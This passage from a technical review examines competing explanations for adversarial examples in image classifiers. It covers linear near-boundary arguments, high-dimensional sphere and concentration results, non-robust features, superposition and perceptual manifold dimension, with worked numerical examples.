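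A linear classifier shows where √(d/k) comes from. Let its weight vector be the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. With d = 10,000 and 25 perpendicular centres, the classifier gives each centre a score of 1 or −1. The weight vector has length 0.05, so each centre lies at distance 20 from the boundary. A network with a separate unit for each cluster can respond near each centre to that centre's cluster alone, which raises the distance to 50. Adding clusters brings the linear classifier's boundary closer to the centres because every cluster adds a direction that an attacker can use.

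Frei and colleagues prove that the trained ReLU networks share this weakness, even though the networks aren't linear. Their result supports the 2014 argument more strongly than the random-weight theorems do, because it concerns trained networks that work well on new data. It applies only to two-layer networks trained to a small loss on data in well-separated clusters.

The data can't be the cause of the vulnerability in this setting. When the clusters are very tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is also accurate on new inputs, but an attacker needs a perturbation of order √d to fool it.

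## Explanations that start from features and data

Frei and colleagues worked with data that some robust classifier could separate. Other theorists have asked whether every classifier is vulnerable on certain kinds of data. If photographs were such data, the near-linearity of networks would matter much less in explaining adversarial examples.

### Errors on a high-dimensional sphere

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses two artificial classes of points, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. Although the classes are 0.3 apart, a classifier with a small error rate on one sphere has errors very close to most points on that sphere.

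Suppose the spheres have 500 dimensions and the classifier mislabels 1% of the inner one, with the errors forming a cap, the region that a flat plane cuts off. Each coordinate of a random point on the inner sphere has a standard deviation of about 1/√500, or 0.045. The plane is therefore 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.104 from the centre, and half of all points on the sphere lie within about that distance of the cap. If the classifier mislabelled only one point in a million, the distance would still be 0.21. In 3,072 dimensions, the two distances shrink to 0.04 and 0.09.

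A cap is the best case for the defender. By the isoperimetric inequality, an error region of any other shape with the same area has at least as many points near it. A flat cut produces a cap, so linearity isn't what puts errors close to most points here. The result is independent of the linear explanation, and it doesn't explain why a network makes errors in the first place or why a single gradient step finds them.

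### Are adversarial examples inevitable?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues extended this kind of argument to more general data in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). According to Li and colleagues, the proof assumes that the data are not too concentrated and that the classifier has no "don't know" category.

The first assumption is very hard for images to satisfy. All possible images, with every value between 0 and 1, form a cube. If a set fills half the cube, at most 0.6% of the cube lies more than a Euclidean distance of 1 from it, however many dimensions there are. So if the images of one class lay evenly over the cube, and the classifier gave other labels to half of it, more than 99% of those images would be misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an image with a different label. That distance is small, since two random images with 3,072 values are typically 22.6 apart.

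If the class is up to U times as dense in places as an even spread would be, up to 0.6% × U of its images may lie farther away. That is 6% when U = 10, and when U is above about 165 the bound guarantees nothing at this distance. If each value varied over only half its range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷². The bound would then apply only at distances above about 26, which is more than the usual distance between two random images.

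Photographs are probably even more concentrated. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the images in one CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions. Another, simpler reason to doubt that the theorem settles the matter for photographs is that it covers every classifier, including people, and people rarely notice the perturbations that fool networks.

A classifier could use the "don't know" category for the space between classes, so that a small perturbation would lead to a refusal instead of a wrong answer. Li and colleagues tested a related change on MNIST by replacing the softmax output with ten independent sigmoid outputs, which can all be low at once. This lowered confidence under FGSM. Accuracy was higher than with softmax for ε below 0.1 but lower for larger perturbations, so the change made errors easier to flag without preventing them.

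Another argument starts from errors on noisy images, and it fits the linear explanation well. Suppose Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per value causes errors on 1% of noisy copies of an image. If the decision boundary is flat, it lies 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 from the original image, while the noise has a length of about 5.5. A modest error rate on noisy images therefore implies an adversarial perturbation much smaller than the noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues made this connection in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019).

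### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the cause in what the data teach. They define a *feature* as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels y of 1 or −1:

- A feature is *useful* if the average of y·f(x) is positive, so that it helps to predict the label.
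- A useful feature is *robust* if that average stays positive after an attacker chooses the worst allowed perturbation for each image.
- A useful feature that fails this test is *non-robust*.

Suppose one coordinate of the input equals the label y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. Another 3,072 coordinates each equal 0.05y plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The attacker may change every coordinate by 0.1.

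| Feature | Accuracy without attack | Average of y·f(x) | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one strong coordinate | 90% | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| The sum of the 3,072 weak coordinates, rescaled | 99.7% | 0.94 | −0.94 |

Each weak coordinate is almost useless alone, but their sum is the better predictor. Training that rewards only accuracy will therefore use the sum, and an attacker can reverse it completely. The attack works as in the 2014 argument, with thousands of small aligned changes adding up. Ilyas and colleagues add a reason for the weights to point in such directions, which is that these weights predict the data better. Networks trained separately on the same task would learn many of the same patterns, which would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between them.

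Their best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such patterns:

1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose another class, such as dog.
2. Add a small perturbation that makes an ordinary network classify the image as a dog. To a person it still looks like a cat.
3. Store the altered image with the label "dog", and do the same for the whole training set.
4. Train a new network on these apparently mislabelled images, and test it on clean images with correct labels.

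On CIFAR-10, the new network classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly when the experimenters chose the wrong labels at random, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original data. In a second version, they gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so that all cats were labeled as dogs, for example, and accuracy was 43.7%. This lower figure is in some ways more impressive, because a network that learned what a person sees in those images would call every clean cat a dog and score close to zero.

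A linear classifier would behave in much the same way. If an attacker adds ε·sign(w) to images labelled 1 and subtracts it from images labelled −1, a second classifier can learn the pattern sign(w) from the perturbations alone. That pattern will often classify clean images correctly too, because w does. The experiment is therefore compatible with the linear explanation, and it counts against the idea that all perturbations are meaningless accidents of one network.

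### Features and bugs

Preetum Nakkiran replied in 2019 that adversarial examples can also be "bugs". He constructed examples that do not rely on non-robust features, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about clean images. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this, but answer that useful non-robust features are enough to keep networks vulnerable, even if other causes exist.

The earlier two-coordinate example of boundary tilting contains such a bug. With k = 10, the perturbation lies mostly along x₂, which carries no information about the class. A new network trained on these perturbed inputs with randomly chosen target labels would learn to rely on x₂ and do hardly better than chance on clean data. A linear classifier can therefore have adversarial examples of either kind, depending on whether its weights follow real or accidental patterns.

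In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common each kind of adversarial example is. Their test uses four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. If a perturbation changes the networks' combined output about as much as a switch between two real classes would, they infer that the perturbation altered features of the data. If the combined output hardly changes, they call the example a bug.

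They also repeated the experiment with examples designed not to transfer, and confirmed that training on them did not generalise. After the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, the attacked network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of these examples and kept the attacker's label for only 3.9%, compared with 95.1% for ordinary PGD examples.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, many successful attacks at very small perturbation limits were bugs, while larger perturbations mostly changed features. Adversarially trained networks resisted bugs well, and an attacker needed a limit of about 32/255 to alter their features substantially. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between bugs and feature changes. Their test also depends on the assumption that networks with different starting weights learn the same features.

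A second experiment by Ilyas and colleagues has held up less well. They rebuilt each training image to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network used. A new network trained on these images in the ordinary way gained some robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy under attack at 8/255 was only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained non-robust features, which would account for the gap. Removing such features from a dataset is evidently harder than the original result suggested.

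### Three features in two dimensions

Another explanation concerns how a network stores features. Interpretability researchers often treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with m units has room for only m perpendicular directions, but if most features are absent from most inputs, it can store more than m features by letting their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues called this *superposition* in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), and suggested a link with adversarial examples.

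A small classifier shows the cost. It receives three numbers, a₁, a₂ and a₃, which are the amounts of evidence for three classes, and should choose the class with the most. It has to store them in two dimensions, along the directions

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1), v₃ = (1, −1)/√2.

Stevinson and colleagues use this arrangement to illustrate interference. The stored vector is h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃, and the score of each class is the dot product of h with its direction. The scores of the first two classes are z₁ = a₁ + 0.71a₃ and z₂ = a₂ − 0.71a₃, so evidence for class 3 raises the score of class 1 and lowers the score of class 2.

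| Input | Evidence (a₁, a₂, a₃) | Scores (z₁, z₂, z₃) | Correct class | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.40, 0.60, 0) | (0.40, 0.60, −0.14) | 2 | 2 |
| More evidence for class 3 only | (0.40, 0.60, 0.15) | (0.51, 0.49, 0.01) | 2 | 1 |
| Small change to all three | (0.455, 0.545, 0.078) | (0.51, 0.49, 0.01) | 2 | 1 |

In the second row, a little evidence for class 3 makes the classifier switch from class 2 to class 1. The third row reaches the same scores with a shorter perturbation, of length 0.11 instead of 0.15. With three dimensions and perpendicular directions, the attacker would need a length of 0.14 just to produce a tie, and the input would then contain equal evidence for classes 1 and 2, so no adversarial example would exist.

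Overlap isn't always harmful. If the three directions are 120 degrees apart, each pair overlaps equally, so the interference cancels whenever the classifier compares two scores. No arrangement of four or more classes in two dimensions achieves this, because comparing k classes requires k − 1 independent differences.

This classifier's scores are linear, and the attack works by aligning small input changes with the gradient of those scores. Superposition therefore completes the linear explanation for this classifier by giving a reason why the score of one class depends on evidence about another.

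### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea by intervention. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them through a ReLU layer. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, since networks tend to store more features when those features are rare. They then attacked each network by adding a little noise and taking a single ℓ2 gradient step, with the perturbation limited to 10% of the average input length.

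Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, meaning that the attack increased their reconstruction error more. However, vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. With a different attack that Elhage and colleagues designed for this kind of network, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99.

Gorton and Lewis also tested the reverse direction by training the toy networks on adversarial examples, which made them store fewer features at a given level of feature rarity. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about half as large in the robust one. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so superposition can't fully explain robustness even in these toy networks.

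Nobody has a way to set the level of superposition in a real network such as ResNet18, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether superposition changes with robustness, not whether changing superposition affects robustness. They compared versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet at different strengths. They couldn't measure superposition directly either, so they measured how well *sparse autoencoders* could rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned features, assuming that more superposition makes this harder. The activations of the more robust networks were easier to reconstruct, which suggests that those networks had less superposition.

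This agrees with the prediction that robustness reduces superposition, but it doesn't show that superposition made the original network vulnerable. The proxy may also reflect something other than superposition, because activations that vary along fewer directions would be easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the autoencoder features that each image activated. In the last stage of ResNet18, PGD raised the average from 126 to 351, as they would expect if attacks work by activating many interfering features. FGSM raised it only to 128. Since FGSM also fools most undefended networks, an attack can succeed without activating many extra features. Gorton and Lewis regard superposition as a possible primary cause of adversarial examples, but concede that their experiments can't measure how much it contributes.

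### Interference in image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues, in work first posted in October 2025, went further in predicting the perturbations themselves. In the small linear networks whose transfer rates appeared earlier, the best ℓ2 perturbation for raising class k over class j points along

Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j),

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and w_j and w_k are the directions from which the network reads the two scores. The perturbations that PGD found had an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction. Random directions had a cosine near zero.

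They also varied the number of classes that a network had to fit into two dimensions. Accuracy under attack was 98.7% with two classes, and fell to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. In a separate test where every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. These results support their claim that superposition can be enough to make a network vulnerable.

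They then inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer and trained it on CIFAR-10. If interference shapes attacks, an attack meant to turn a truck into a car should also raise and lower the scores of unrelated classes in a pattern that the output weights predict. The correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, and 0.16 when it had ten. Strong weight decay had an effect similar to a narrow layer because it made the network use fewer dimensions even when more were available.

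However, the accuracy under attack is evidence against interference at the output being the main cause. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255, accuracy was 11.5% with two dimensions and 13.8% with ten, so the wider layer hardly helped even though it greatly reduced the interference between classes. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose much more, from 50.2% to 77.2%, and Stevinson and colleagues cite this contrast to show that the vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity. The figures also imply that something else makes the wide network vulnerable, perhaps interference in earlier layers, which they didn't measure, or a different mechanism. They expect an attack to exploit whichever weakness needs the smallest perturbation.

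Stevinson and colleagues also differ from Ilyas and colleagues on what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues treat robustness as a property of the feature, the data and the allowed perturbations, whereas for Stevinson and colleagues the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other directions it overlaps. The two ideas can be combined, since a network may learn fragile patterns and also store them in overlapping directions.

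### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's *perceptual manifold* for "cat" as the set of all possible inputs, including meaningless ones, that the network classifies as a cat with more than 90% confidence. They argue that this set has so many more dimensions than the set of real cat pictures that it comes close to every other image. They call the mismatch *exponential misalignment*, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

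To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient of the cat probability until it passes 90%, keeping every value between 0 and 1. After collecting many samples, they compute the variances λ₁, λ₂, … along the principal directions of the collection. Their main measure of dimension is the *participation ratio*,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Three equal variances give a dimension of 3, while variances of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 1.4. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. These distances become more alike as the dimension rises, with a median ratio of 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.04 in twenty. This method underestimates high dimensions unless the number of samples is enormous, so Salvatore and colleagues treat its results as lower bounds.

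| Network | Dimensions of the input | Participation ratio of a class | Same measure for real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks tested | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, matching images to a text | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |

CLIP has no fixed classes, so they used a threshold on the similarity between image and text. A string of random letters gave almost the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom".

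Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower dimensions, and a smaller set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend. The relation is far from proportional. One network reached 43.21% robust accuracy even though its classes had dimensions of 1,397 to 3,016. Most samples look like noise to a person. A few resembled the right animal, but only in the most robust networks and for the classes with the lowest dimensions, such as one network's deer class, which had a dimension of 80.

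In a simple model relating dimension to distance, the accepted set is a randomly placed ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D. The directions the ellipsoid lacks contribute (D − d)/6 to its average squared distance from a random image. With D = 3,072, this is 509 for d = 20 and 2 for d = 3,060. The ellipsoid's own directions also contribute, by an amount that depends on its width. In simulations, the total squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as d rose. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, far above the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5, so the model reproduces the direction of the effect but not the size of real adversarial perturbations. In the real networks, the measured distance did approach zero as the dimension rose.

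This correlation is partly built into the method. Every sample begins as random noise, which varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a short path reaches 90% confidence, the samples remain close to that noise, so the measured dimension is bound to be high. A longer path lets the network change the samples more. Dimension and distance are therefore not independent measurements, and nobody has yet lowered the dimension directly to test whether this improves robustness. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of their networks had been trained to reduce it.

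A high dimension also does not guarantee vulnerability. Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier for black and white half-images assigns roughly half of a 10,000-dimensional cube to each class, so each class extends in nearly every direction, yet the classifier has no adversarial examples. Random noise lies close to its boundary, while the real images lie far away. For the trained CIFAR-10 networks, however, Salvatore and colleagues confirmed that the distances to the boundary from noise and from real images rise and fall together.

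They object that the linear explanation struggles to account for PGD's advantage over FGSM, but their own explanation has the same problem. High dimension implies that some accepted image lies nearby, but not whether an attacker needs one gradient step or many to reach it.

The two accounts are also closer than the objection suggests. A two-class linear classifier accepts every input far enough to one side of a plane, a region that extends in every dimension of the input. Near-linearity would therefore tend to produce the large, noise-filled classes that Salvatore and colleagues found. Their measurements also show how little the images a network accepts have in common with the images people would put in the same class, which the 2014 argument left out.
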